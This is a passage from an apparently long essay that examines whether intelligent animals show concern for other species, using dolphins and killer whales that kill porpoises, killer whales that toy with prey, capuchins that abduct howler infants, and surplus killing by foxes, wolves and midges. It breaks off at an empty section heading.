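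A young chimpanzee may seek out a gorilla because playing is fun, so play and tolerance don't necessarily show concern. But the contrast between Goualougo and Loango suggests that a species' intelligence alone doesn't determine how it treats others, since chimpanzees at the two sites are equally clever as far as anyone knows. Food, territory and past acquaintance are likelier reasons for the difference.

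### Whose yawns chimpanzees catch

An experiment with captive chimpanzees suggests how far their emotional contagion extends. Like people, chimpanzees sometimes yawn when they see another yawn, and some researchers use this as a measure of involuntary empathy. In 2014, Matthew Campbell and Frans de Waal reported showing chimpanzees videos of familiar people, unfamiliar people and gelada baboons, a species unfamiliar to the chimpanzees. In each category, some videos showed yawning and control videos did not. The researchers combined the results with earlier data on videos of other chimpanzees.

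| Who was yawning | Did chimpanzees catch the yawns? |
|---|---|
| Chimpanzees from their own group | Yes |
| Familiar people | Yes |
| Unfamiliar people | Yes |
| Unfamiliar chimpanzees | No |
| Gelada baboons | No |

The chimpanzees did not catch yawns from unfamiliar chimpanzees, even though they watched them more than anyone else, so lack of attention cannot explain the result. Campbell and de Waal suggest that hostility to strangers interfered. If biological similarity mattered most, unfamiliar chimpanzees should have had more effect than unfamiliar humans. A lifetime of human care had apparently led the chimpanzees to see humans in general as companions, much as living with one hooded rat led albino rats to help other hooded rats.

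The result shows that chimpanzees can catch yawns from other species. It also gives a possible reason why they might not catch them from red colobus, which wild chimpanzees know mainly as food, but the experiment did not test this. Wild chimpanzees see red colobus often, whereas the captive chimpanzees had no experience of geladas. Chimpanzees' response to a yawn is also weak evidence of how they would respond to a scream, and catching a yawn does not show a wish to help.

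Familiarity does not reliably protect other chimpanzees either. When the Ngogo group split, the attackers killed former members of their own group. Aaron Sandel, who led the study, told ASU News (*Rare, violent rift discovered in Ngogo chimpanzee group from 'Chimp Empire'*, 2026) that the new group identities "overrode cooperative relationships that existed for years". Such attacks may have an evolutionary reason. *Female fertility and infant survivorship increase following lethal intergroup aggression* reports that after Ngogo's chimpanzees killed many of their neighbours and took over land, the Ngogo females had more infants, and more of those infants survived. This benefit makes it less surprising that chimpanzees can ignore the distress of animals whose signals they must understand very well, though it does not show what the attackers felt.

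### Bonobos hunt monkeys too

Bonobos, which are as closely related to humans as chimpanzees are, also hunt monkeys. They have a reputation for being gentler than chimpanzees, and they deserve it for how they treat their own species, since observers have recorded almost no killings of one bonobo by another. Southern and colleagues note that both sexes hunt, and that bonobos hunt individually when an opportunity arises instead of searching for prey.

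Kuni's care for a stunned starling therefore doesn't show how bonobos treat every small animal they can catch. Animals that are peaceful with their own species may not be gentle with prey, and a bonobo may respond quite differently to a bird lying on the ground than to a monkey fleeing through the trees. To find out whether bonobos are gentler hunters than chimpanzees, researchers would need to compare how the two species treat similar prey after catching it, including how quickly they kill it and whether they ever let a crying infant go.

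## Why do dolphins and killer whales kill porpoises they do not eat?

Bottlenose dolphins and some killer whales kill porpoises, which are small relatives of dolphins, and leave the bodies uneaten. The usual victim, the harbour porpoise, is no obvious threat to either species. Chimpanzees eat most of the monkeys they kill, so a chimpanzee that ignores a monkey's screams may just want the meat. These attackers lose no meal by letting a porpoise go, so if intelligence brings concern for weaker animals, that concern should show here.

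### How bottlenose dolphins kill porpoises

In *Violent Interactions Between Bottle-Nosed Dolphins and Harbor Porpoises*, Ross and Wilson (1996) reported that 63 per cent of the harbour porpoises stranded around the Moray Firth in Scotland had died of injuries, including multiple fractures and damaged organs. Cuts in their skin looked like tooth marks. According to CBS News' *Dolphins*, Wilson compared the marks with jaws in museums to identify the attacker. The spacing of the marks matched the teeth of bottlenose dolphins, which live in the firth, and witnesses had seen four violent encounters between the two species.

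The 63 per cent figure covers only porpoises found dead on beaches. Porpoises that die near the coast are more likely to wash up than those that die far out at sea, so dolphins may cause a smaller share of all porpoise deaths.

The attacks have continued. In *The Dead Do Tell Tales*, Lennon, Storm and colleagues (2025) analysed post-mortem reports on porpoises stranded in Scotland between 2009 and 2024. Many of the dolphins' victims were well-fed juveniles with few parasites, from which they infer that dolphins prefer porpoises in good condition. But many of the other porpoises had starved or died of disease, so porpoises that died suddenly from any cause would look healthy by comparison. Even so, the dolphins were clearly not killing only starving animals.

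Tony Patterson, of a veterinary centre in Inverness, told CBS News that one to three dolphins chase a porpoise and ram it with their beaks, sometimes hard enough to throw it high out of the water. The twisting rips blubber and muscle from the bones. Patterson said the dolphins do not try to eat the porpoise and lose interest as soon as it is dead.

The biologist Caroline Weir saw an attack from her window in Scotland and described it in *Dolphins attack a harbour porpoise* (2014). Several dolphins rammed a porpoise and repeatedly threw it into the air, but she never learned whether it died. News outlets combined her photographs with pictures of two dead porpoises she had collected two days earlier and several miles away, and reported that dolphins had killed both for fun. They also blamed the dolphins for gaping wounds around the dead animals' eyes, but Weir thought scavenging birds had almost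 certainly caused them.

Dolphins off California kill porpoises in much the same way. *Breakdown* (Lussenhop, 2009) describes footage of male dolphins in Monterey Bay trapping a porpoise, battering it with their beaks, scraping its skin with their teeth, and leaping onto it to force it under and drown it. *“Porpicide” in California* (Cotter, Maldini and Jefferson, 2011) gives eyewitness accounts of three attacks there between 2007 and 2009, and attributes 44 porpoise deaths in California since 2005 to dolphins. Of the dolphins present at the three attacks, 61 per cent were definitely male and another 31 per cent probably were. Some males may have been at more than one attack, so these percentages are only a rough guide to how seldom females take part.

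Bottlenose dolphins also attack other marine mammals. *Bottlenose dolphins (Tursiops truncatus) aggressive behavior towards other cetacean species* attributes the deaths of 14 striped dolphins and two Risso's dolphins in the western Mediterranean to bottlenose dolphins, based on tooth marks, broken bones and damaged organs. Observers in Belize have also reported bottlenose dolphins attacking manatee calves. Manatees eat seagrass and other plants, so the dolphins were not competing with them for fish.

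A dolphin can attack porpoises alone. In the autumn of 2016, a lone male spent three months off Germany's Baltic coast, where bottlenose dolphins rarely appear. Six of the porpoises that washed up there in September and October had injuries from blunt force. Pathologists had recorded only six other such cases in almost 30 years, among more than 1,400 porpoises. People had seen the dolphin in the area for at least six days before each body turned up. None of the six had his tooth marks and nobody saw an attack in German waters, but witnesses in Denmark saw the same dolphin attack porpoises.

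This dolphin also sought physical contact with swimmers and divers, who found him extremely friendly. Their stories alone would have made him seem a good example of kindness between species.

Another lone male moved from Scotland to southern Denmark in 2019. In *Harbor porpoise displacement by a solitary bottlenose dolphin in the Baltic Sea*, Filatova, Fedutin and colleagues report that underwater recorders detected far fewer porpoises where he spent his time than in nearby waters without him. The porpoises may have left or gone quiet, but either response suggests that they were avoiding him.

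### Killer whales that eat only fish

Killer whales are the largest members of the dolphin family. The Southern Residents, a population off the west coast of North America, live in three groups called J, K and L pods and eat only fish, mainly Chinook salmon. *Harassment and killing of porpoises (“phocoenacide”) by fish-eating Southern Resident killer whales* (Giles, Teman and colleagues, 2023) covers 78 episodes from 1962 to 2020 in which these whales treated a porpoise in a way that could have harmed it. The reports came from researchers, whale-watching companies, stranding networks and the public.

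The whales killed a porpoise in 28 of the episodes, including 12 in which its death was likely but not confirmed. The porpoise's fate in the other 50 is unknown. No observer saw a whale eat any part of a porpoise, although the whales are endangered and short of salmon. Deborah Giles told the Encyclopedia of Puget Sound that part of her wants the whales to take a bite "and be less hungry".

Episodes often began with a chase. The median episode lasted 35 minutes, and the longest lasted five hours. The whales pushed the porpoise with their snouts, held it in their mouths, balanced it on their heads or carried it between them. Some rammed it, threw it or slapped it with their tails. Whale watchers described whales letting a porpoise escape and then catching it again.

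Observers could judge the porpoise's age in 40 of the episodes with a single victim, and in 32 of these (80 per cent) it was a newborn or calf. The true share of young victims may be lower, because observers reported no age for another 31 lone victims, and the age of a tiny calf is easier to judge than that of a half-grown porpoise. Post-mortems on seven porpoises killed by the whales found only one with an illness that might have made it an easier target.

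Males and females took part at almost the same rate. For whales of each age, the table compares the number of days researchers saw them with how often they took part.

| Sex and age in years | Times taking part | Rate per 1,000 days seen |
|---|---|---|
| Female calves, 0–2 | 4 | 3.0 |
| Female juveniles, 3–10 | 16 | 3.7 |
| Females of breeding age, 11–42 | 54 | 3.3 |
| Older females, 43 and over | 8 | 1.5 |
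| Male calves, 0–2 | 6 | 2.9 |
| Male juveniles, 3–10 | 20 | 3.5 |
| Adolescent males, 11–19 | 13 | 2.4 |
| Adult males, 20 and over | 13 | 2.7 |

Juveniles have the highest rates, but most of these differences are small enough to be chance. The exception is the low rate among older females, but Giles and colleagues made several comparisons, and one of them could easily have come out this way by chance.

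Other fish-eating killer whales rarely harass porpoises. Giles and colleagues learned of five episodes among the Northern Residents and two among the Alaska Residents. Two porpoises probably died in these episodes. Researchers and whale watchers spend a lot of time with both populations in parts of their ranges, so a lack of observers does not easily explain the difference. Researchers have never seen fish-eating killer whales harass a porpoise around Kamchatka or the Commander Islands in Russia. Dall's porpoises have even travelled with groups of killer whales in the Commander Islands.

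### Are they killing competitors?

On land, predators often kill other predators without eating them. Giles and colleagues cite a review of predators killing other predators, which found information on whether the killers ate their victims for 21 species. Three never did, and eight did only sometimes. Lions, for example, kill large numbers of cheetahs and wild dogs. A predator that kills a rival may have more prey for itself.

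Competition for food does not explain the porpoise killings well. Cotter and colleagues found that dolphins and porpoises in California have little overlap in diet and differ in where they live. Weir notes that their diets overlap more in the Bay of Biscay, so competition may matter more in some parts of Europe. McEntee, MacQueeney and colleagues (2023) add in *Infanticide and Sexual Conflict in Cetaceans* that females should attack too if food is at stake, but nearly all the dolphins at the Californian attacks were male.

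Competition is an even weaker explanation for the Southern Residents. Porpoises eat very little salmon, and observers never noted the whales feeding before or during an episode. A whale that wanted to get rid of a rival would have little reason to carry it around for half an hour. Dall's porpoises do steal scraps of salmon from Northern Residents. This seems to agitate the whales, but a researcher who watched it happen never saw them attack the porpoises.

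In California, the dolphins have also had little time to evolve a special response to porpoises. Warm water during the El Niño of 1982–83 brought bottlenose dolphins north into central California, where their range now overlaps with that of harbour porpoises (Jacobson 2015). So whatever makes these dolphins attack porpoises probably evolved for some other purpose.

### Practice for killing dolphin calves

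The porpoise killings may be linked to infanticide, the killing of infants of an animal's own species. Pathologists who examined eight bottlenose dolphin calves from the Moray Firth area concluded that other dolphins had killed five of them. The calves were in the same size range as the porpoises that dolphins had attacked. Dunn, Barco and colleagues found similar injuries in nine calves from the east coast of the United States (*Evidence for Infanticide in Bottlenose Dolphins of the Western North Atlantic*, 2002). One had a bite wound on its jaw that matched the teeth of an adult bottlenose dolphin.

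Killing a calf can benefit a male if he then fathers the mother's next one. Bottlenose dolphins usually nurse a calf for about four years, and a mother seldom conceives until she is close to weaning it. If she loses a newborn, she can conceive again within weeks or months. McEntee and colleagues reviewed infanticide in six species of toothed whale, the group that includes dolphins and porpoises. The attackers were mostly adult males, usually with no close ties to the mother, and the victims were mostly newborns. But no study has yet shown that a male who killed a calf went on to mate with its mother.

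Porpoises could be substitutes for dolphin calves in two ways. Males may attack them to practise killing calves, a skill that will help them later. Or any small animal of roughly the right size and shape may trigger a male's urge to attack calves, with no benefit to him. This would be spillover, the process that may lead humpbacks to defend seals, though here it harms the other species. If the attacks are practice, young males should be especially keen, since they have the most to learn, whereas if they are spillover, the attackers should be males of the age that usually kills calves. Nobody has published enough attackers' ages to tell which explanation is right.

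Neither version of the infanticide explanation fits all the evidence. Risso's dolphins grow about as large as bottlenose dolphins, so an adult would make a poor stand-in for a calf. Patterson describes dolphins losing interest once a porpoise dies, but in one attack in the Moray Firth, an adult dolphin kept hitting a calf that was already dead. Still, infanticide is the best available explanation for why the attackers are nearly always male and why they use the same violent methods on porpoises as on calves.

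Dolphins seem unlikely to mistake the porpoises they kill for dolphin calves. Toothed whales can apparently detect early pregnancy by echolocation, so a male that rams a porpoise for several minutes should be able to tell that it isn't a dolphin. If dolphins did make this mistake, the killings would show how they treat their own species rather than other species.

Infanticide is a much less likely explanation for the Southern Residents. McEntee and colleagues describe only one case in killer whales. In 2016, an adult male and his mother from a mammal-eating population chased and killed a newborn off British Columbia. Giles and colleagues found that the Southern Residents handled porpoises less aggressively than in that attack, and that females took part as often as males.

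### Sexual aggression

Male dolphins may attack porpoises because the males are highly aggressive in the mating season, and not for any reason involving calves. Cotter and colleagues suggest that high testosterone may contribute, since the attacks in Monterey Bay came at the height of the breeding season. A shortage of females ready to mate might add to the males' aggression.

The timing is less convincing elsewhere. British dolphins kill porpoises all year round, most often in June, although their main breeding season runs from July to September. The deaths in the German Baltic came in autumn. In California, summer is also when porpoises come closest to shore, so dolphins meet more of them then.

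McEntee and colleagues point out that researchers would struggle to distinguish a male practising an attack from one that is just aggressive and has found an easy target. Both accounts can be true. High testosterone may trigger a particular attack, while the benefits of infanticide explain why males evolved to respond to testosterone this way. The elephants that killed rhinoceroses in South Africa also had high testosterone at the time, and they were certainly not practising to kill elephant calves.

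Sexual aggression does not explain what the killer whales do. Observers saw no genital contact with a porpoise in any of the 78 episodes, and calves and juveniles were as involved as adults.

### Play or hunting practice?

Giles and colleagues think the Southern Residents may be playing. Biologists usually count behaviour as play if it has no immediate use, seems enjoyable, and recurs without always taking the same form. The episodes fit this description. Several whales sometimes passed a porpoise between them as if trying to keep it out of the water. In two episodes they repeatedly let go of a dead porpoise and dived to fetch it, which they had no reason to do if they only wanted it dead.

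The whales may also be practising for hunting salmon. A newborn harbour porpoise is about 80 centimetres long and weighs 7.7 kilograms, compared with about 90 centimetres and 13.5 kilograms for an adult Chinook salmon. Older females, the most experienced hunters, took part least.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. Young porpoises are easier to catch than adults, and the harbour porpoises' calving season overlaps with the whales' time in the area. The whales also seem to take whichever porpoises are available. Before 1994, six of the ten recorded episodes involved Dall's porpoises, but harbour porpoises became the main victims as they grew more common and Dall's porpoises declined. Older females might have less interest in any kind of rough play. Chasing a porpoise could improve a young whale's hunting, but balancing one on its head for half an hour would teach it little about catching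 salmon.

Mammal-eating killer whales sometimes harass salmon without eating them. A whale that lives on seals has little to learn from chasing salmon, so play is the more natural explanation. The same may be true of salmon-eating killer whales that chase porpoises.

Play could also be part of the explanation for bottlenose dolphins. Cotter and colleagues suggest that attacking porpoises may keep males' fighting skills sharp, and McEntee and colleagues add that it may strengthen bonds between males. Bonding cannot be the whole reason, because the lone male in the Baltic had no partners to bond with.

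Even if killer whales harass porpoises because they enjoy it, that does not explain why the porpoise's struggles do not put them off. They might not recognise its distress, or they might recognise it and not mind. Killer whales live in close family groups and must read one another's behaviour well, so it seems less likely that they completely fail to notice.

### Care or torment?

Third, Giles and colleagues suggest that some whales are trying to look after the porpoise. Killer whales lift their own calves out of the water and carry ill or dead ones. In 2018 a Southern Resident named J35 carried her dead newborn for 17 days over about 1,600 kilometres. According to the Encyclopedia of Puget Sound, she had taken part in harassing porpoises three times, all before 2018.

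Giles and colleagues support this idea by noting that 59 per cent of the females that harassed porpoises were of breeding age when first seen doing it. But a female that lives to 43 is of breeding age for about three quarters of her life, so the figure is not evidence that motherhood prompts the behaviour. Males harassed porpoises just as often, which is hard to explain if the main cause is a mother's urge to care for a calf.

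In September 2008, members of L pod cradled a newborn Dall's porpoise between them at the surface. The calf did not need to be held up, because it could swim and its mother was nearby, and it eventually swam away towards her. Observers might still suspect care, since the scene could pass for a rescue in a photograph.

Dolphins can give the same misleading impression. The Sea Watch Foundation's *dolphin attacks on moray firth harbour porpoises* describes a dolphin coming out of the water with a porpoise resting on its beak. Someone who saw only that moment might recall stories of dolphins holding up tired swimmers, but a witness to the whole event called it "brutal".

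Even within a species, lifting can be part of care or an attack. McEntee and colleagues report that dolphins attacking a calf often ram it out of the water from below, while mothers carry threatened newborns on their backs and heads. During one attack in Belize, an adult female who may have been the calf's mother behaved both aggressively and helpfully towards it.

The whales' actions before and after lifting a porpoise are better evidence of their motive than the lift itself. A porpoise needs help to breathe only if it is struggling to reach the surface, and a helper should let it leave once it can swim. The Southern Residents often began with a chase, and some recaptured porpoises that had got away. In six episodes they made a long dive, after which the porpoise either did not reappear or was dead at the surface. Porpoises breathe air, so keeping one under water is not care, though a whale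 trying to help might do it by accident.

Most episodes therefore look more like capture than rescue. There may be exceptions. Sarah Teman, who led the study with Giles, told the Encyclopedia of Puget Sound that the motive could vary between whales and even from day to day. The caregiving view can explain why a whale might approach a porpoise calf, but it also predicts that animals ready to give care will sometimes spare infants. The killer whales seem drawn to young porpoises, but being young did not keep those porpoises safe.

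### Why the two species may have different reasons

The injuries suggest that dolphins and killer whales are doing different things. Bottlenose dolphins hit porpoises hard enough to break their bones. Some porpoises killed by Southern Resident killer whales had punctured skin and internal bleeding, but others had damage visible only under a microscope. Porpoises killed by mammal-eating killer whales had broken bones and missing body parts, so killer whales can clearly do much more damage when they mean to.

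Bottlenose dolphins and Southern Resident killer whales also have different social lives. Male bottlenose dolphins often form alliances that compete with other males for females, and they may meet mothers whose calves they could not have fathered. McEntee and colleagues suspect that calves are most at risk where males often meet such mothers. In Shark Bay, Australia, where females live among males they already know, researchers have seen no attacks on calves in more than 38 years. A male Southern Resident stays with his mother for life and may handle a porpoise alongside his relatives.

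The most likely explanation is therefore that male dolphins attack porpoises with an aggression that evolved for use against dolphin calves, and that killer whales are mostly playing. Neither explanation requires malice. But in both species, the porpoise's distress seems to do little to restrain the attacker, even when the attacker would lose nothing by stopping. This is some of the clearest evidence against the view that more intelligent animals show more concern for other species.

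The Northern Residents rarely harass porpoises, although they belong to the same species as the Southern Residents, also eat salmon and live near porpoises. Nobody has suggested that they are less intelligent, so something other than intelligence must account for the difference, as with the chimpanzees that play with gorillas in one forest and kill them in another. The Southern Residents' behavior therefore doesn't show that intelligence makes animals cruel.

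### A harmful habit that whales may learn from one another

The most likely cause among the Southern Residents is social learning, in which animals pick up a behaviour by watching and copying others. The first whales that researchers could identify harassing a porpoise alone or with relatives belonged to L pod. A female, L5, and two of her offspring harassed a seal in 1987 and a Dall's porpoise in 1992. Between 1976 and 2005, L pod harassed porpoises significantly more often than J or K pod, after adjusting for how often researchers saw each pod. From 2006 to 2020, the three pods no longer differed significantly.

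The rate of porpoise harassment rose significantly in K pod, may have risen in J pod, and barely changed in L pod. More people were watching the whales in the later years, which would make any behaviour seem to spread, but that should have raised the rate in every pod. The evidence for K pod is thin, because it took part in only ten episodes in the whole period. Nor has anyone shown that a particular whale began harassing porpoises after watching another do it. Copying is still more plausible than the same habit arising separately in each pod, particularly because younger members of several families took it up after their older relatives.

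These whales have copied one another before. In 1987 a female in K pod began carrying a dead salmon on her head, and within weeks members of J and L pods were doing it too. Nobody saw them do it the following summer.

Copying helps killer whales solve problems, because a young whale can learn from its relatives what it might never discover alone. Copying can spread harmful habits just as easily, as the neutral view of intelligence would predict. Kind habits could presumably spread in the same way, but the ability to copy doesn't make a whale choose them over harmful ones. The salmon fad ended within a year, whereas porpoise harassment has lasted for decades and has involved 19 of the 23 Southern Resident families.

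## Does toying with other animals take intelligence?

The killer whales that harass porpoises off Washington and British Columbia eat only fish, so they never eat the porpoises. Other killer whales do eat mammals, and sometimes catch a seal, let it go and catch it again before killing it. This looks crueller than a quick kill, but it may not take unusual intelligence, since cats treat mice in much the same way.

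### What killer whales do with live prey

At Punta Norte in Argentina, killer whales rush into the shallows to grab sea lion pups. *Daredevil Ocean Hunters* (Harris, 2024) describes about a dozen attacks there in two hours. After each one, several whales repeatedly released and recaptured the pup before killing and eating it.

In *Occurrence and behaviour of transient killer whales*, Baird and Dill timed kills by mammal-eating killer whales around southern Vancouver Island. They watched the whales for 434 hours between 1986 and 1993 and saw 138 attacks, nearly all on harbour seals. Only two attacks failed. The whales killed some seals in less than a minute but took up to 38 minutes over others. They could kill and eat a seal in about two minutes, but often took longer. The seal's size did not explain the extra time, and the longer cases often included the leaping, slapping and body contact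 typical of play.

Baird and Dill did not count how many seals the whales toyed with, and some slow kills had practical causes. When seals seemed to be hiding in underwater crevices, for example, the whales took turns waiting below. Baird's *Predators, Prey, and Play* describes two whales that killed nine seals in three and a half hours. They averaged 23 minutes to find, kill and eat each one, so they cannot have toyed with most of the seals for long.

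Throwing an animal is not a reliable sign of toying either. Killer whales off California ram sea lions and hit them into the air with their tails to subdue them. A sea lion can bite, so it makes sense to stun it first.

Killer whales' attacks on seabirds are harder to explain. McInnes and colleagues list seabirds among the prey of killer whales in Monterey Bay, but Ford (1998) found that they do not appear to be an important food for mammal-eating killer whales. Observers near Vancouver Island have seen these whales kill or wound seabirds without eating them.

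Killer whales may occasionally do the same to seals. *Suspected surplus killing of harbor seal pups (Phoca vitulina) by killer whales* (Gaydos, Raverty and colleagues, 2005) describes five pups that washed up in Washington State in the autumn of 2002. Each was missing some or all of its head, but the rest of the body was largely uneaten. Four had puncture wounds that matched a killer whale's jaw. Nobody saw the attacks, and volunteers had found no such injuries on the 281 dead seals reported in the area since 1982. Gaydos and colleagues thought the whales might have been playing, training their young or simply killing more than they needed.

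### Does it train the young?

A calf's presence when adult killer whales throw prey does not show that the adults are teaching it, or that it learns anything. People who watch this behavior often assume that it is a lesson. Mahoning Matters reports that a whale-watching company in Monterey Bay saw a killer whale knock a sea lion almost 20 feet into the air, and said that older whales were teaching the youngest calf. IFLScience also treats a video of killer whales throwing seabirds as a lesson.

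At the Crozet Islands in the southern Indian Ocean, some killer whales hunt seals by deliberately stranding themselves on the beach, which can kill a whale that fails to get back into the water. *Development of intentional stranding hunting techniques in killer whale (Orcinus orca) calves* (1995) describes two young females practising this technique. According to Science News' *Culture of the Sea*, the biologist Christophe Guinet watched a calf catch a seal largely on its own after the calf had spent a long time observing and practising. He concluded that mothers spend years showing their young how to hunt.

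But Guinet's evidence is about catching seals from a beach, and a whale that releases a seal in open water has already caught it. Baird and Dill directly tested whether adults prolong kills to teach younger whales. If they do, groups with younger whales should take longer, but Baird and Dill found no significant link between the time taken and the age of either of the two youngest whales in the group. The test could have missed occasional lessons, but it doesn't support the idea that training explains most slow kills.

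Even if killer whales use live prey to teach their calves, this would not require a large brain. Adult meerkats, which are small mongooses, bring their pups dead scorpions, then live ones without stingers, and finally intact ones. The researcher who describes this in National Geographic's *Watch video of a mother orca hunting in front of her baby* thinks a killer whale that took her time with a sea turtle was probably teaching too. A stronger test would check whether mothers handle prey differently when their calves are watching, and whether those calves become better hunters sooner.

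### Is it play?

The psychologist Gordon Burghardt proposed five criteria for recognising play in any species. *Are These Cats Playing?* (Gajdoš Kmecová, Pet'ková and colleagues, 2021), a review of cat behaviour, lists them. To count as play, a behaviour has to meet all five in at least one respect. The table applies the criteria to the whales that released and recaptured sea lion pups at Punta Norte.

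| Burghardt's criterion | Does the behaviour meet it? |
|---|---|
| It is not fully functional in the form or setting in which it occurs | Probably. Releasing a pup delays the meal and risks losing it, though it might tire the pup or train a young whale |
| It is voluntary, pleasurable or done for its own sake | Yes. Nothing forces the whales to let go, and they do it repeatedly |
| It differs from the serious version in form or timing | Yes. The whales add releases between the catch and the kill |
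| The animal repeats it, but not in a rigid form | Partly. It followed every attack, but Harris does not say how much it varied |
| It begins when the animal is fed, healthy and free from stress | Unknown. The whales were hunting and may have been hungry |

The whales were therefore probably playing, but their hunger matters, and Baird and Dill could not tell how hungry their whales were either. Comparing seasons might have helped, because the whales ate much more in late summer, when there were many inexperienced young seals. Baird and Dill write that the whales took longer over each kill during the rest of the year, which we would not expect if they toyed with seals mainly when well fed. But Gaydos and colleagues, who include Baird, cite the same study as showing the opposite.

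Calling the behaviour play does not make it a sign of great intelligence. Researchers have used Burghardt's criteria to identify possible play in lizards, fish, octopuses and wasps. The criteria also take no account of how the other animal feels, so a killer whale throwing a terrified seal could count as playing, just as it could if it were throwing a piece of seaweed.

### The sunfish that was already dead

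In July 2026 a study in the journal *Frontiers in Ethology* described killer whales in the Gulf of California smashing dead sunfish to pieces. The researchers left the reason open, but the headline of AFP's *Killer whales* (2026) said the study had found that the whales did this "for fun".

ABC7 New York's *Orcas filmed pulverizing sunfish* (2026) describes the first case, which the lead author, Kathryn Ayres, filmed in 2024. An adult female held a sharptail sunfish that her group had killed earlier. Just as she let go, an adult male rammed it at high speed, and it burst into thousands of pieces. A juvenile ate some of the small pieces while the adults fed on the rest.

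Marín (2026) reports in *Orcas discovered to play at exploding fish* that the second case was in September 2025 and that this fish was dead too. The researchers suggest that the adults may be breaking up food for their young, or that they may be playing. Their most speculative idea is that the whales benefit from spreading the microbes in the fish's jelly-like coating. Ayres told ABC News that the whales might be feeding their young and enjoying themselves at the same time.

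Ramming a dead fish suggests intelligence, because one whale had to let go just before the other struck. It is not evidence of cruelty, because a dead fish cannot suffer. Only two cases have been recorded, so nobody knows how common the behaviour is or whether the same whales were responsible both times.

### Chimpanzees with hyraxes and owls

Chimpanzees eat most of the monkeys they hunt, but at Bossou in Guinea they sometimes catch animals without eating them. *Capturing and Toying with Hyraxes (Dendrohyrax dorsalis) by Wild Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)* (Hirata, Yamakoshi and colleagues, 2001) describes an adolescent female that carried a tree hyrax, a small furry mammal, for 15 hours. She groomed it and slept with it in her nest, while nearby adults ignored it. On another occasion, two adolescent males timidly inspected a small hyrax. Hirata and colleagues concluded that chimpanzees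 at Bossou do not regard hyraxes as prey.

The female may have treated the hyrax as an infant, much as Eve the siamang treated a baby bird, or as a child treats a doll. A live hyrax would probably have been terrified by the grooming, however kind it looks and whatever she intended.

*Responses toward a trapped animal by wild bonobos* (Hayashi, Ryu and Ohashi, 2012) reports that chimpanzees at Bossou rarely eat the animals they capture, even when severe handling has killed them, and sometimes carry the body around as a toy. Observers have also seen bonobos toy with captured animals. *Bird in the hand* describes two owls that Bossou chimpanzees caught in 2009 and used as toys, and notes that the chimpanzees that catch animals without eating them are mostly young. This fits play or curiosity better than a lasting taste for cruelty. If chimpanzees also play with dead animals, the victim's suffering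 cannot be the only attraction.

### Capuchins that carry off baby howlers

Young capuchins on Jicarón Island in Panama carried off baby howler monkeys, but they did not seem to be playing with them or hunting them. Researchers had set up automatic cameras on the island in 2017 to study the capuchins' use of stone tools. According to the Max Planck Society's *Capuchin monkeys caught abducting baby howlers*, doctoral researcher Zoë Goldsborough noticed a capuchin carrying a howler in footage from 2022. She and her colleagues published their findings in *Current Biology* in 2025.

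According to The Washington Times (2025), the researchers recorded five immature male capuchins carrying 11 infants, all less than four weeks old, over 15 months. Particle News reports that the capuchins carried them for up to nine days, and that one male, nicknamed Joker, started the behaviour before four others took it up.

The capuchins did not wound the infants but had no milk for them. At least four infants died, and *Capuchin monkeys have developed a very disturbing 'social tradition' of abducting babies* reports that the researchers believe none survived. Adult howlers called to the missing infants from nearby trees. The capuchins gained no food from the infants and no extra attention from their own group.

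Goldsborough's team suspects boredom. Her colleague Meg Crofoot points out in Discover Wildlife's *It looked so wrong* that the island has no predators and few competitors, which leaves a highly intelligent monkey with a lot of free time. The abductors also belong to the group that uses stone tools, and on Jicarón only males use tools or abduct howlers. But boredom cannot be the whole explanation, because other capuchins on the island presumably have easy lives too, and Smithsonian magazine (2025) reports that nobody has seen them abduct howlers. Free time may have given Joker the chance to start the habit, and the other males probably copied him.

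Goldsborough also told the magazine that howlers are more docile than capuchins, so stealing their infants is probably less risky. If so, the young males chose victims whose parents were unlikely to fight back.

The capuchins may not have wanted the infants to suffer. A young male may not know that a newborn needs its mother's milk, or realize that carrying it around is making it weaker. But a monkey troubled by the infant's condition could have put it down near the adults that were calling. The cameras recorded only what passed in front of them, so they cannot show how often the infants cried or how the capuchins responded.

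### Why cats play with mice

Cats have much smaller brains than killer whales or chimpanzees, and they toy with prey under ordinary circumstances. Gajdoš Kmecová and colleagues describe an argument that this is hunting held back by fear rather than real play. A rat can bite, so a cat that wants to attack it but is afraid of injury may dart in, bat at it and jump back. These exaggerated movements look playful but may keep the cat out of reach of the rat's teeth.

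Kittens learning to attack mice show this mixture of approach and retreat. They also bite a dead mouse sooner than a live one, which suggests that a moving mouse makes them hesitate.

Hunger seems to have two opposite effects. Hungry kittens bite mice sooner, so hunger can shorten the apparent play. But hunger also makes cats toy with large prey such as rats, and bat at large toys they would otherwise ignore. Both effects make sense if hunger makes a cat bolder. It may then kill a mouse at once, but approach a rat without daring to finish the attack. In that case, its behavior would not meet Burghardt's requirement that play begin when the animal is fed and relaxed.

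A cat can also perform one part of a hunt without the others. In one experiment, cats that were eating almost always left their food to kill a rat, then brought it back to the dish and went on eating. They could want to kill without looking for food. Similarly, a cat might keep wanting to chase and seize a mouse without yet wanting to give it the killing bite.

Fear Free Pets' *What Current Science Tells Us About Cat Play* reports that, according to the researcher Mikel Delgado, experience with prey seems to improve cats' hunting but play does not. Cat owners often assume that play helps too. A cat that toys with live prey is also gaining experience with prey, so practice could still be part of the reason cats do it.

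None of these explanations requires the cat to know that the mouse is suffering.

### Foxes, wolves and midges

Killing prey without eating it is at least as widespread. Stuart's *The incidence of surplus killing by Panthera pardus and Felis caracal* quotes the zoologist Hans Kruuk, who in 1972 defined surplus killing as killing prey that neither the killer nor any member of its family or social group eats from. Others use the term more loosely for killing more than the predator can eat at the time. Gaydos and colleagues note that researchers have reported surplus killing in red foxes, spotted hyenas and mink.

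A fox in a henhouse is the most familiar example. Wildlife Online's *Does surplus killing represent a waste of energy for foxes?* explains that food is unpredictable in the wild, so a fox benefits from taking what it can, and it may kill easy prey even when it isn't hungry. In the wild, the other birds would usually escape while the fox dealt with the first. Hens in a coop can't escape, so the fox still has easy prey within reach and keeps killing. It may come back for some of the bodies if people leave them alone.

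Wolves do this too, though rarely. Discover Wildlife's *5 animals that kill excessively* describes a Wyoming pack thought to have killed 19 elk, 17 of them calves, in one night in 2016. It also describes the larva of a small midge, *Corethrella appendiculata*, which lives in water-filled tree holes and can kill around 200 mosquito larvae, far more than it can eat. It may benefit by removing competitors. Killing to excess takes hardly any intelligence, since even an insect larva can do it.

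### What intelligence adds

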